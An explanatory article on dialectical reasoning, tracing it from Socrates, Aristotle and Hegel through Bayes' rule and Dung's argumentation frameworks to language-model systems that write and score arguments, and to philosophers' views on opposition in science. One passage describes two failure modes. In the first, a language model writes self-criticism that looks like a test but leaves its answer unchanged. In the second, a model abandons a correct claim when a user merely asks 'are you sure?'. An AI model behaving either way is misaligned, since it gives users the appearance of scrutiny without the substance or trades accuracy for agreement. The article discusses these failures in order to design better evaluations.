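# Dialectical reasoning and self-critique in AI systems

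## What is dialectical reasoning?

Dialectical reasoning is the practice of testing a claim against objections and rival claims, and accepting it only as long as it survives them. The word "dialectical" comes from the Greek for "to converse". Philosophers have disagreed about what the practice can achieve since Plato wrote his dialogues in the fourth century BC. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want machines to do something similar, by criticising their own answers or arguing with one another.

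Suppose Anna, a town councillor, says that a new roundabout has made a junction safer, because crashes there fell from twelve a year to eight. Ben, a colleague, objects that crashes fell by a third all over town that year, because a factory closed and traffic dropped. Anna checks the figures and finds that Ben is right about total crashes, and that the factory closure explains the fall at the junction at least as well as the roundabout does. But crashes that injured someone fell from six to one at the junction, while elsewhere they fell by only a third. So Anna replaces her first claim with a narrower one, that the roundabout has made crashes less severe.

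Ben raised an objection and offered a rival explanation, and Anna's second, narrower claim is better than her first because it accounts for both. She has not proved it, since the numbers are small, and she should drop it too if next year's figures go the other way. Philosophers call such a conclusion defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable now but Anna may have to withdraw it if new information or objections arrive.

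### Socratic questioning

In several of Plato's dialogues, Socrates cross-examines people who have a reputation for wisdom. Scholars call this procedure the elenchus, and Benson (2009) describes its form in *Socratic Method*. Socrates asks a question, often about how to define a virtue, and the other person gives an answer, p. Socrates asks further questions, and the person agrees to other statements, q, r and s. Socrates then shows that q, r and s together entail that p is false, so the four statements cannot all be true.

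The philosopher Sally Haslanger, in *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*, works through an example from the *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father, defines piety as what he is doing now, prosecuting the wrongdoer. He also agrees that piety is the same thing in every pious action, and that many pious actions have nothing to do with prosecution. These three beliefs are inconsistent, so he gives up the definition.

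Euthyphro could have kept his definition and denied that piety is the same in every case. Haslanger compares him to someone who believes that Jones is the best chess player in town, that the best player always wins, and that Jones lost last night to Smith. This person must give up one of these beliefs, but logic does not determine which. The sensible course is to drop the weakest, which here is surely the belief that the best player always wins.

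Gregory Vlastos, whose work shaped the modern debate, asked how Socrates could claim to have refuted p when he had shown only that it conflicted with q, r and s, premises he never argued for. Benson replies that Socrates could not claim this and did not think he had refuted p. Socrates requires only that the other person believe q, r and s. That person also believes p, so p starts with no worse standing than the premises. On this reading, a round of questioning shows only that the person's beliefs conflict and that they lack knowledge.

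Other scholars think Socrates could get more out of the elenchus, especially by repeating it. Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher* in the London Review of Books, suggests that Plato ended with renewed confidence in the elenchus as a route to truth by way of consistency. Repetition helps because when a belief conflicts with one set of beliefs after another, giving it up becomes the easiest way to restore consistency. But a consistent set of beliefs can still be false, and as Haslanger points out, a person can restore consistency by giving up the one belief that was true. A machine that checks its answers only against its other answers would have the same limitation.

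Of the 34 people who talk with Socrates in the dialogues, Benson counts 21 whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept their own ignorance. Others revise their answer, offer a new one, or admit that they cannot put what they know into words, and Euthyphro leaves. Scholars also disagree about whether Socrates uses a single method. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) recounts that Vlastos, under criticism, conceded that his account of the elenchus fitted only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*.

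### Aristotle on where premises come from

Aristotle, Plato's student, distinguishes dialectical reasoning by its premises. In the *Topics*, he defines reasoning in general as an argument in which, once certain things are laid down, something else necessarily follows. Reasoning is a demonstration when it starts from premises that are true and primary, meaning that they command belief by themselves, or from premises that rest on these. It is dialectical when it starts from generally accepted opinions. According to *The Aristotelian elenchus*, these are the opinions of everyone, of most people, or of the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most celebrated).

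In Aristotle's scheme, a dialectical conclusion can follow from its premises as strictly as a demonstrated one. But a valid argument can still have a false conclusion, as Kakas (2025) illustrates in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*. If all bananas are four-legged, and all four-legged things are runners, then all bananas are runners. A dialectical conclusion is defeasible because someone may overturn one of the opinions it rests on.

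Dialectic also involves an opponent. *On Sophistical Refutations* describes dialectical arguments as those that start from accepted premises and conclude the contradictory of a given thesis, so one party defends the thesis and the other tries to refute it. Aristotle contrasts this with teaching, where the learner takes the principles of the subject on trust.

Aristotle gives dialectic a role in science, even though its premises are weaker than those of scientific demonstration. George's *Dialectic and Proof in Topics 1.2* lists the uses that Aristotle names, which are training, ordinary conversation, and raising difficulties on both sides of a question so that it becomes easier to see what is true and what is false. Aristotle then adds another use, which concerns the first principles of each science. A science cannot demonstrate its own first principles, since every demonstration within it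 starts from them. For example, a geometer cannot use a theorem to answer someone who doubts an axiom, but the two of them can examine the opinions that people hold about the matter and see which ones withstand objections.

Kakas, a computer scientist, proposes Aristotle's dialectical argument as the logical basis for AI reasoning. He argues that demonstrative certainty has served the mathematical sciences well but suits AI badly, because real problems have many sides and call for conclusions that can be withdrawn. Experiments would have to show whether his proposal works.

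### Hegel, and a formula that is not Hegel's

In the early nineteenth century, G.W.F. Hegel thought that Plato's dialectic stopped too soon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016) explains, the traditional response to premises that lead to a contradiction is to discard them, which leaves the inquirer with nothing until a new idea turns up. Hegel answered that a refutation always refutes something in particular. A concept breaks down because it is one-sided in a specific way, and that failure gives the next concept some content. Hegel called this "determinate negation".

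Hegel described three "moments", or sides, of the process. In the first, a concept seems to have a fixed definition. In the second, the definition proves one-sided, and the concept turns into something opposed to it. The third unites the two. The standard example comes from the start of Hegel's logic, which begins with the thought of pure Being, bare presence with no further description. Because this thought has no content, nothing distinguishes it from the thought of Nothing. The thought of Nothing is equally empty, so it leads back to Being. Becoming, the passage from one to the other, includes both. Hegel described this change with the German verb *aufheben*, which means both to cancel and to preserve, because Becoming replaces Being and Nothing but still needs them for its definition.

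Something like this happened to Anna. Ben's objection defeated her claim about the number of crashes but left open the question of severity, so the way the first claim failed shaped the second. Ben also brought in an outside fact, though, the closed factory, and Hegel allowed nothing from outside. He held that each concept's own content forces the next step, and that the series ends in a final, all-embracing concept he called the Absolute. This is much harder to accept. The Hegel commentator J.N. Findlay, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, complained that in some cases the third concept is only one possible way of uniting the first two. If so, nothing forced the step. One can accept that failures are informative without accepting that each step is necessary.

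Johann Gottlieb Fichte used the terms "thesis, antithesis, synthesis" for his own procedure in *The Science of Knowledge* in the 1790s. Many readers know Hegel's method by this formula, though it is not Hegel's own. Fichte posits the self, opposes it to everything that is not the self, and removes the conflict by making each limit the other, so that each has only part of reality. The philosopher then looks for new opposites within that union and unites them, repeating the process toward a complete unity that nobody reaches in finite time.

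Stewart (1996), in *The Hegel Myths and Legends*, reports that the scholar Gustav Mueller traced the spread of the label, as applied to Hegel, to Karl Marx. According to Mueller, Marx learned it from Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus, a writer on German philosophy. WEHD's *Heinrich Moritz Chalybaus* dates Chalybäus's history of philosophy from Kant to Hegel to 1837. Ten years later, in *The Poverty of Philosophy*, Marx presented the three terms as Hegel's dialectics while mocking the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

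Stewart treats the question as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia is more cautious, and probably fairer. It says the thesis-antithesis-synthesis pattern fits Being, Nothing and Becoming, and that some scholars still defend versions of it, but that many other transitions do not fit. W.T. Stace, who taught the formula, complained that some of the triads contain four terms, and one section of the logic has only two parts. Hegel objected to forcing a subject into threes.

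### Three ideas under one name

"Dialectic" can mean a method of argument, such as Socrates' questioning of Euthyphro, or a theory of how knowledge grows, in which people reach better views by finding what is wrong with their current ones. Hegel offered such a theory, Karl Popper attacked it, and Imre Lakatos later gave an account of mathematics in which mathematicians improve proofs by responding to counterexamples.

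Dialectical materialism is a claim about the world, not just about thinking. Its followers, who drew mainly on Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, held that matter and society develop through internal contradictions, according to general laws. One such law is that gradual changes in quantity eventually turn into changes in kind.

These ideas share a history, but each can be right or wrong independently. Anna can test her claim against Ben's objection without holding any view about what causes historical change. Whether an AI system can reason dialectically is a question about argument and the growth of knowledge, and dialectical materialism doesn't answer it.

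### The AI terms, and what would count as the real thing

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, which enables it to answer questions, write arguments and act through tools. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, code or laboratory software. A language model with no tools has to answer the question about the roundabout from its training and whatever the question contains, while an agent could also fetch the crash records.

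Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its outputs more likely when they earn a higher score, called the reward. The score may come from a person, another model or an automatic check.

Critic, verifier and judge are roles, and one model may fill several of them in turn. A critic looks for faults in a proposed answer, as Ben did. A verifier scores or checks a finished answer or proof, as a program does when it confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. A judge, which may be a person or a model, reads the arguments and decides which answer or side is right, like a council that votes once Anna and Ben have finished.

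A model can criticize its own answer, but it can also produce fluent self-criticism without testing the answer, because it has learned from human writing, much of which shows people having second thoughts. Suppose a model gives Anna's first claim, adds a paragraph saying that the numbers are small and other causes are possible, and then repeats the claim unchanged. The added paragraph had no effect on the conclusion, even though it looks like a test. Marx similarly criticized Proudhon for listing the good and bad sides of each economic category and mistaking the list for dialectic.

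The opposite failure occurs when a model drops its claim as soon as a user writes "are you sure?", even though the user has only applied pressure and given no reason to change it.

A conclusion changes for the right reasons when the change depends on the content of the objection. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals by changing one detail of the objection at a time. If the user points out that crashes fell by a third all over town, the model should withdraw or narrow its claim that the roundabout made the junction safer, but it should keep the claim if the user reports that crashes elsewhere held steady. An objection that the roundabout is ugly should make no difference, however confidently the user states it.

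Experiments that challenge a model's answers should count the right answers it abandons as well as the mistakes it corrects. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always switches when challenged will correct every wrong answer and also change every right answer to a wrong one. If the experiment counted only corrections, the model would get a perfect score.

In Kakas's view, current neural networks, the technology underlying language models, only appear intelligent and have no mechanism for high-level thought. The roundabout test can be used without settling that dispute, because it concerns how conclusions respond to objections, whatever produces them. A harder problem is that a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its revised answer, even when the revision is correct and depends on the right fact.

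## How does it differ from deduction and induction?

### Deduction, induction and abduction

A deduction is valid when its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. If John is late he will miss the train, and John is late, so he will miss the train. Silva (2023), in *Coherence of Inferences*, uses this example to explain the standard view that a valid deduction stays valid when premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. News that the train is delayed might make someone doubt the first premise, but anyone who still accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion.

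In induction, the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Europeans had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans were white. In 1697, the Dutch explorer Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Australia. Every earlier observation was still true, but the conclusion was false. Induction is therefore nonmonotonic, and its conclusions are defeasible.

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, supports a theory by how well it would explain the data. By the early twentieth century, doctors knew that lung cancer was more common among smokers. As Dellsén, in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, points out, the theory that smoking causes cancer explains this much better than coincidence does. It also does better than the theory that cancer causes smoking, which the statistician R.A. Fisher seriously proposed. (Fisher suggested that a developing cancer might cause an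 irritation that leads people to smoke.)

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who introduced the term, described abduction as reasoning from a surprising fact to a theory that, if true, would make the fact a matter of course. The fact then gives reason to suspect that the theory is true. This is weak support, because incompatible theories can pass the same test. For example, Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning consumes oxygen explains why a burning object goes out in a vacuum, but so does the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, since a vacuum contains no air to take the phlogiston up. According to Dellsén's summary, Gilbert Harman's 1965 version allows someone to infer a theory if it explains the data better than any competing theory they have considered.

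Scientific arguments usually mix these kinds of inference. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models could tell them apart. Each model read the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications* and rebuilt the reasoning as a tree, labelling every step as deduction, induction or abduction. A panel of three models then voted on whether each step was logically valid. The best performer, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 41% of its steps right. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The task may also partly explain the low scores, because it allowed only one label per step and real arguments may not divide so cleanly.

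### Bayes' rule and the hypotheses nobody listed

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the results.

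Suppose Anna, the councillor with the roundabout, considers two explanations for the fall in crashes at the junction. She gives the roundabout a probability of 0.7 and a drop in traffic across the town a probability of 0.3. Then Ben tells her that crashes fell by a third everywhere. If the roundabout was responsible, a similar fall elsewhere would be a coincidence, so she gives Ben's evidence a likelihood of 0.1. If the drop in traffic was responsible, the evidence is much less surprising, so she gives it a likelihood of 0.6.

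The roundabout hypothesis now has a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the traffic hypothesis 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Together they make 0.25. Dividing 0.07 by 0.25 gives 0.28, so the explanation that Anna favoured at 70% has fallen to 28%, and its rival has risen to 72%. (Researchers call the size of such a shift Bayesian surprise.)

These probabilities add up to one only because Anna assumed that one of her two explanations is right. Suppose the police also stopped recording minor crashes that year. If she had thought of this, she might have given it a prior of 0.1, scaled the other two priors down to 0.63 and 0.27, and given the town-wide fall a likelihood of 0.9 under the new hypothesis. The same calculation would then give 51% to traffic and 29% to the change in recording, which would put both ahead of her original explanation, the roundabout, at 20%.

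The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, while missing another that the same evidence supported about as well and that later scientists accepted. Harman's version of abduction has the same weakness, since it ranks only the theories someone has considered.

Anna could set aside some probability for "something else". But to update it, she would need to know how likely the town-wide fall is if something else is the cause, and that depends on what the other cause is. She can't find the missing hypothesis by calculation, but an opponent might suggest it, as Ben did when he brought up the closed factory. Once his explanation is on her list, Anna can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change her probabilities, so the rule is compatible with wanting an opponent.

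### Who has to prove what

Under Bayes' rule, evidence has the same effect whoever produces it, but in a dispute it also matters who is responsible for producing it. *Logical Dialectics* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, works through a legal dispute over an affidavit (a sworn written statement). The proponent argues that the document looks like an affidavit and that documents that look like affidavits usually are. The opponent asks why this document should be one of the usual cases. In many formal models of dialogue, the proponent would now have to give a reason or withdraw the claim. The law instead allows the proponent to presume that the document is what it looks like, and the opponent has the burden of proving otherwise.

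So the opponent finds a handwriting expert who says the signature is a forgery. The burden shifts, and the proponent finds a second expert who says it is genuine. Each expert's testimony is a reason to distrust the other's, and neither side can make progress by repeating its expert's claim. The proponent then argues that the second expert has an international reputation, while the first comes from an obscure university.

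The proponent's original argument has the same premises throughout, but it stands at the start, falls when the first expert testifies, and stands again at the end. Whether it stands depends on the arguments people have made so far, the answers to them, and who now has the burden of replying. Definitions of validity and inductive strength leave out these factors because they relate one set of premises to one conclusion.

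### Argumentation frameworks

In the 1990s the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung found a simple way to calculate which arguments stand at a given point in an exchange. His starting point was an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". An argumentation framework, as defined by Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, has only two components, a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. The theory ignores what the arguments are about. It rests on a few definitions:

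- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The grounded extension is the set that a cautious reasoner accepts. To find it, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until there is nothing more to add.

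Take three arguments about the junction. Argument A is that the roundabout made it safer, because crashes there fell by a third. Argument B, which attacks A, is that crashes fell by a third all over town. Argument C, which attacks B, is that the town-wide figure is unreliable because the police had entered only nine months of reports.

No argument attacks C, so it goes into the grounded extension first. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker, so C defends A, and A goes in as well. B is excluded because C attacks it. The set containing only A is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B.

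Now someone attacks C with argument D, that the police have since entered the missing reports and the fall is still a third. We have to start the calculation again. Nothing attacks D, so we accept it and reject C. C was B's only attacker, so we accept B too. Because B attacks A and no accepted argument attacks B, we reject A.

D is not about roundabouts, and A and B are unchanged. Adding D still removed one conclusion and restored its rival, whereas adding a premise to a valid deduction can never remove its conclusion.

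Sometimes neither argument in an exchange wins. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was. Each argument attacks the other, so neither is unattacked and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, the largest admissible sets, for a reasoner who is willing to take a side. This example has two, one for each argument. The two handwriting experts were deadlocked in the same way until the proponent gave a reason to prefer one of them.

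Dung showed that most of the main systems of defeasible reasoning then used in AI were special cases of his theory. One was Raymond Reiter's default logic, which lets people draw a plausible conclusion as long as they have no information to the contrary. Dung's theory also covers solutions to some problems in economics and game theory.

Because the theory leaves out the content of arguments, a bad objection counts as much as a good one. If someone lists "the roundabout is ugly" as an attack on A and nobody answers it, A is rejected. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to judge which objections bear on which claims, which is often the hard part.

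### Popper and the problem of contradictions

Opponents in a dispute contradict each other, and some followers of Hegel and Marx concluded that logic should allow contradictions. Karl Popper (1940) made the best-known attack on this idea in *Was ist Dialektik*, the German version of his essay "What Is Dialectic?". His main argument is that anyone who accepts a contradiction can prove anything.

Suppose someone accepts that the roundabout made the junction safer and also that it did not. The first statement implies that either the roundabout made the junction safer or the Moon is made of cheese, since an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. By the second statement, the roundabout did not make the junction safer, so the Moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other sentence, so a theory that contains a contradiction is uninformative because it rules nothing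 out.

Popper agreed that contradictions have driven a good deal of intellectual progress, but he thought they do so because people refuse to accept them and therefore change their theories. On this view, the sound part of dialectic is trial and error, in which people propose a theory, look for its faults, and try another. This method is also central to his account of science as falsification. He thought it explained the struggle between ideologies too, a struggle he considered characteristic of the development of human thought as a whole. Peluso notes in *A Dialética Ressuscitada* that Popper returned to this point in his autobiography, where he said that thesis, antithesis and synthesis could be read as a form of his own method.

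Groisman (2007), in *What is Dialectic*, objects that the three-part formula Popper criticizes is only one aspect of dialectic as dialectical materialists now understand it. That may be a fair defense of their view, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to accept contradictions, because the proof about the Moon doesn't depend on the formula.

Logicians who work on paraconsistent logic answer more directly by rejecting a step in the proof. Suppose a statement can be both true and false, and that "the roundabout made the junction safer" is both. Then "either the roundabout made the junction safer or the Moon is made of cheese" is true, because its first part is true (as well as false). "The roundabout did not make the junction safer" is also true. But "the Moon is made of cheese" is only false. The last step of the proof goes from true premises to a conclusion that isn't true, so it is invalid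 in this logic, and a contradiction no longer proves everything. The philosopher Graham Priest goes further and holds that some contradictions really are true.

The paraconsistent logicians have shown that Popper's conclusion depends on which logic one adopts. Whether any contradiction is true is a separate and much more contested question, but one can test a claim against objections without settling it. Most dialectical reasoning does not need the theory of logic that Popper's objection addresses. Anna and Ben, for example, contradict each other, but neither accepts both sides. An argumentation framework may likewise include any number of conflicting arguments, but the set of arguments it accepts is always conflict-free.

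### Is dialectic a separate kind of inference?

Some philosophers think that induction is itself dialectical. *Two Problems of Induction* (1985) starts from the fact that logicians have agreed rules for checking whether a deduction is valid, whatever its subject, but no such rules for inductive strength. One bar of copper that conducts electricity may be enough to show that all copper does. But a million emeralds do not show that all emeralds are "grue", Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The two arguments have the same form, and the second has far more instances, but the first is stronger because of background knowledge about which properties it makes sense to generalise.

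The paper concludes that inductive strength is not a relation between statements, and that induction should be studied using a formal theory of dialogue. It also uses dialogue to explain a difference that had puzzled earlier philosophers, between reasons for proposing a hypothesis and reasons for accepting it. If Fred says he just saw Bob at home, that is a reason to propose that Bob is at home, and it still counts as evidence after other witnesses confirm it. The evidence supports the hypothesis in the same way both times, but it has a different role at each stage of the inquiry.

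Induction does depend on background knowledge, but that doesn't show that it requires a dialogue. Someone who uses Bayes' rule can put background knowledge into the priors and get different answers for copper and for grue emeralds without talking to anyone, although the priors still have to come from somewhere.

Silva takes the opposite view, that every inference is deductive. Reasoners aim to be coherent, and on this account a coherent reasoner must treat the premises as sufficient for the conclusion. If the conclusion turns out to be false, the reasoner must give up a premise. On this view, people retract beliefs because inference is monotonic. The black swans forced a retraction because anyone who had treated the white ones as sufficient evidence could not keep that belief and accept the black ones.

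Leo Groarke defended a related view, "deductivism", by filling in missing premises. For example, someone might argue that because 96% of adult Americans watch more than ten hours of television a week and Davis is an adult American, Davis watches more than ten hours. Groarke makes this argument valid by adding the premise that Davis is among the 96%. *Logical Dialectics* accepts that this is useful because it reveals a hidden assumption. But the new premise is a presumption, which people may rely on until someone gives evidence against it. The affidavit argument depends on the same kind of presumption. So even if every step is deductive, a theory of reasoning still has to explain who may presume what, how counterarguments work, and how to choose between conflicting arguments.

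This conclusion seems right, and Dung's theory supports it. Given a complete list of arguments and attacks, the grounded extension follows deductively. The first verdict on the roundabout, that A stands, depended on the list being complete, but D was missing from it. Dialectic is better understood as a procedure than as a fourth kind of inference. It governs which arguments get onto the list and which conclusions people may keep for now. The arguments themselves can be deductive, inductive or abductive.

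### Language models that argue, with a formula for the verdict

People used to have to write the arguments and attacks by hand before a computer could calculate which ones stood, but language models can now write them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) built a system that uses three steps to check whether a claim is true. The model first writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and in a deeper version it also writes an argument for and against each of those. Next, the model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. Finally, a fixed formula combines the scores, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

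The formula works upwards from the bottom of the tree. For each argument, it combines the strengths of the supporters into one number and the strengths of the attackers into another. Each number is one minus the product of (1 − strength) for every argument in the group, so two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75. If the attack number is larger, the argument loses a fraction of its score equal to the difference between the two numbers. If the support number is larger, the score rises by that fraction of the distance between it and 1.

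Suppose the claim about the roundabout starts at a neutral 0.5, with a supporter of strength 0.6 and an attacker of strength 0.8. The attacker is stronger by 0.2, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the system classifies it as false. An objection of strength 0.5 to the attacker reduces the attacker's strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The supporter is now stronger by 0.2, so the claim rises to 0.6. This is the same pattern as when C defended A, except that arguments can now be partly defeated.

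Freedman and colleagues tested the system on claims adapted from three sets of questions, about common misconceptions, everyday reasoning and medicine. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, though they describe the two as comparable. With one layer of arguments and a starting score supplied by the model, the system beat chain-of-thought in 4 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in 17. Across all 22, it averaged about two percentage points lower. With GPT-4o, the largest model they tested, it scored 83% on medical claims, against 85% for chain-of-thought.

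The starting score strongly affected accuracy. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments, GPT-4o's accuracy on medical claims fell to 74%. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 22 comparisons. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's starting score for the claim, and less from the arguments it wrote. Adding a second layer of arguments did not reliably help.

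The stronger case for the system is that people can see why it reached a verdict and can challenge it. Unlike a model's written reasoning, the arguments and their scores determine the verdict arithmetically. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of a fallacious argument that the model had scored 0.9. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. Freedman and colleagues also proved that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's final score. But the scores come directly from the model, without explanation.

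*MArgE* (2025) extends this design by merging trees of arguments from several models before applying a formula. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) adds an interface where users can change the arguments and get a revised verdict. In both the original system and the app, a correction affects only the current case, so the same mistake can recur in the next.

In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) tested a system called ArgEval on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each treatment, with conditions such as the patient's age. For each patient, the system drops the arguments whose conditions don't apply and calculates a score from the rest. The test covered 360 invented patients and nine treatments,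 and compared ArgEval's scores with labels from rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed.

The best version matched 88% of the labels, against 86% when the researchers asked the same model for a score directly. Other versions did much worse, and one matched only 44%. The researchers then took a version that matched 80% and corrected its advice for a single patient. They adjusted some scores for one dose of radiotherapy and reworded two descriptions, so that the model would recognise when a tumour's location rules out surgery. The match rate over all the patients rose to 88%, about the same as asking that version's underlying model directly. One correction therefore fixed many answers, which is an advantage over correcting them one at a time. Part of the gain probably came from the test's design, however, because the invented patients differed in only five characteristics and the labels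 followed fixed rules, so one mistake would recur in many cases.

The newest comparison is less encouraging for the original design. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) gave models the text of debates, court arguments and online discussions and asked them to predict the outcome. A model that answered directly was right 74% of the time. Freedman and colleagues' system, using the same model, was right 65 to 66% of the time, although it ran with the neutral starting score that had already done badly in the earlier tests.

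Han and colleagues then built their own version, in which the model argues from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. The starting score comes from a separate model that gives probabilities for fixed answers. This version reached 78%, but the separate model reached 77% without any arguments. When the separate model was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Most of the benefit came when the separate model was unsure.

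Some evidence suggests that the formula itself helps. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, scores and starting probability and let it decide, its accuracy was 75%, three points lower than with the formula. But these tests measure how well a system predicts which side will persuade an audience or win a case, and that side may be wrong.

The same researchers also used Dung's grounded extension to check facts against web documents. Each passage counts as an argument, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it attributed the tear to vomiting. A separate model rated the article's text as more credible than its headline, so the method rejected the headline, and the language model,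 which had answered yes without this step, correctly answered no.

With ten passages per question, the grounded extension kept every passage in 73% of cases on one set of questions, 82% on another and 94% on a third. In those cases, it could not help the model choose between passages. When Han and colleagues used the method only in cases where it excluded at least one passage, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points over a model that simply read the passages.

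## Why would science need opposition?

An argumentation framework can evaluate only the objections someone has put into it, and people who like a theory seldom look for objections to it. Several philosophers have concluded that inquiry needs opponents. They disagree about what opponents contribute, and some also thought that science depends on people who ignore criticism for long periods.

### Hearing the other side

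In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty*, which defends free discussion partly on the ground that nobody is infallible. Mill distinguished two ways of treating an opinion as true. Someone may presume that it is true because critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed, or may assume that it is true in order to stop them from trying. He thought that only the first gives a fallible person any right to confidence. Even the Catholic Church, he pointed out, listens to a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint. He added that people could not be so sure of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. (Physicists did go on questioning it, and Einstein's theories replaced it.)

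Mill thought that people whose opinions are true also need opposition: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." The same facts usually have more than one possible explanation, so the case for oxygen consists partly of reasons for rejecting phlogiston. Someone who has never heard the case for phlogiston doesn't have those reasons.

Mill thought people should hear objections from those who believe them and will argue for them as hard as they can. He did not think it enough to learn them from one's own teachers, who present them along with the answers. He recommended imagining opponents only where no real ones exist, and giving them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find.

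### Conjectures and refutations

Popper's case for trial and error rests on a point of logic. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes the claim by deduction. Popper therefore held that scientists should make bold conjectures and try hard to refute them. He did not count a theory as scientific if no possible observation could conflict with it. He called a theory that survives serious tests "corroborated", meaning only that it has passed its tests so far.

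In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) tells a possibly apocryphal story that is a good example of what Popper objected to. A chemistry professor explains to a class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. A student points out that, according to the table, it is shorter. The professor replies that this is still easy to understand and gives a different reason. Since his theory could explain either result, neither result supports it.

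Scientific theories are harder to refute in practice than the claim about swans. A theory yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, for example about the instruments and the calculations. When a prediction fails, scientists, like Haslanger's chess fan, cannot determine by logic alone which assumption to give up. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

### Several hypotheses at once

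People also find it hard to attack their own theories. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin wrote that as soon as people think of a satisfying explanation, they feel a "parental affection" for it. They notice the facts that fit, neglect the others, and force the theory and the facts to fit each other. Calling the theory provisional does not prevent this, because its author is still fond of it. Chamberlin's remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the outset, so that the investigator has no favourite.

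Chamberlin used the basins of the Great Lakes as an example. Some geologists said that they were old river valleys with blocked outlets, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the Earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought that all of these had happened and that none was sufficient alone. Geologists therefore had to work out how much each had contributed, which someone who had set out to defend the glacial explanation would probably never attempt. He admitted that the method has drawbacks. Students prefer the simple explanation that glaciers scooped out the lakes, and a person who follows several lines of thought at once finds it difficult to put them into words.

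Platt combined Chamberlin's idea with refutation in a procedure he called strong inference:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones, and start again.

One of his examples comes from the 1950s, after James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that DNA has two strands. When a cell divides, the strands might stay together or separate. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl grew bacteria in a heavy form of nitrogen, which made their DNA heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. If the strands stayed together, the next generation would have both heavy and light DNA. Instead, all of it had an intermediate weight, as it would if each molecule had one old strand and one new one.

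Platt believed this habit explained why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. He also expected it to make science less quarrelsome, because when scientists each have several theories, they can refute one without defeating a colleague, and the conflict is only between ideas.

Platt's historical claim has not held up well. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that he never showed that successful sciences use his method more than others do, and that closer histories of some of his own examples do not support his claim. They add that nobody can list every alternative, which is the problem Stanford raised, and that no experiment can be decisive if the Duhem-Quine thesis is right. According to a later article, also titled *Strong Inference*, Platt wrote an inspirational tract that both his critics and his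 followers took too seriously.

McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden truth. Those who ran strong tests were much less likely to get close to it than those who ran simple tests of a single false hypothesis. McDonald argues that the value of a strategy depends on how the truth relates to the explanations that come easily to mind, which nobody knows in advance. The experiment counts against Platt's idea that strong inference is always the fastest route, but one experiment can't show that it is usually worse.

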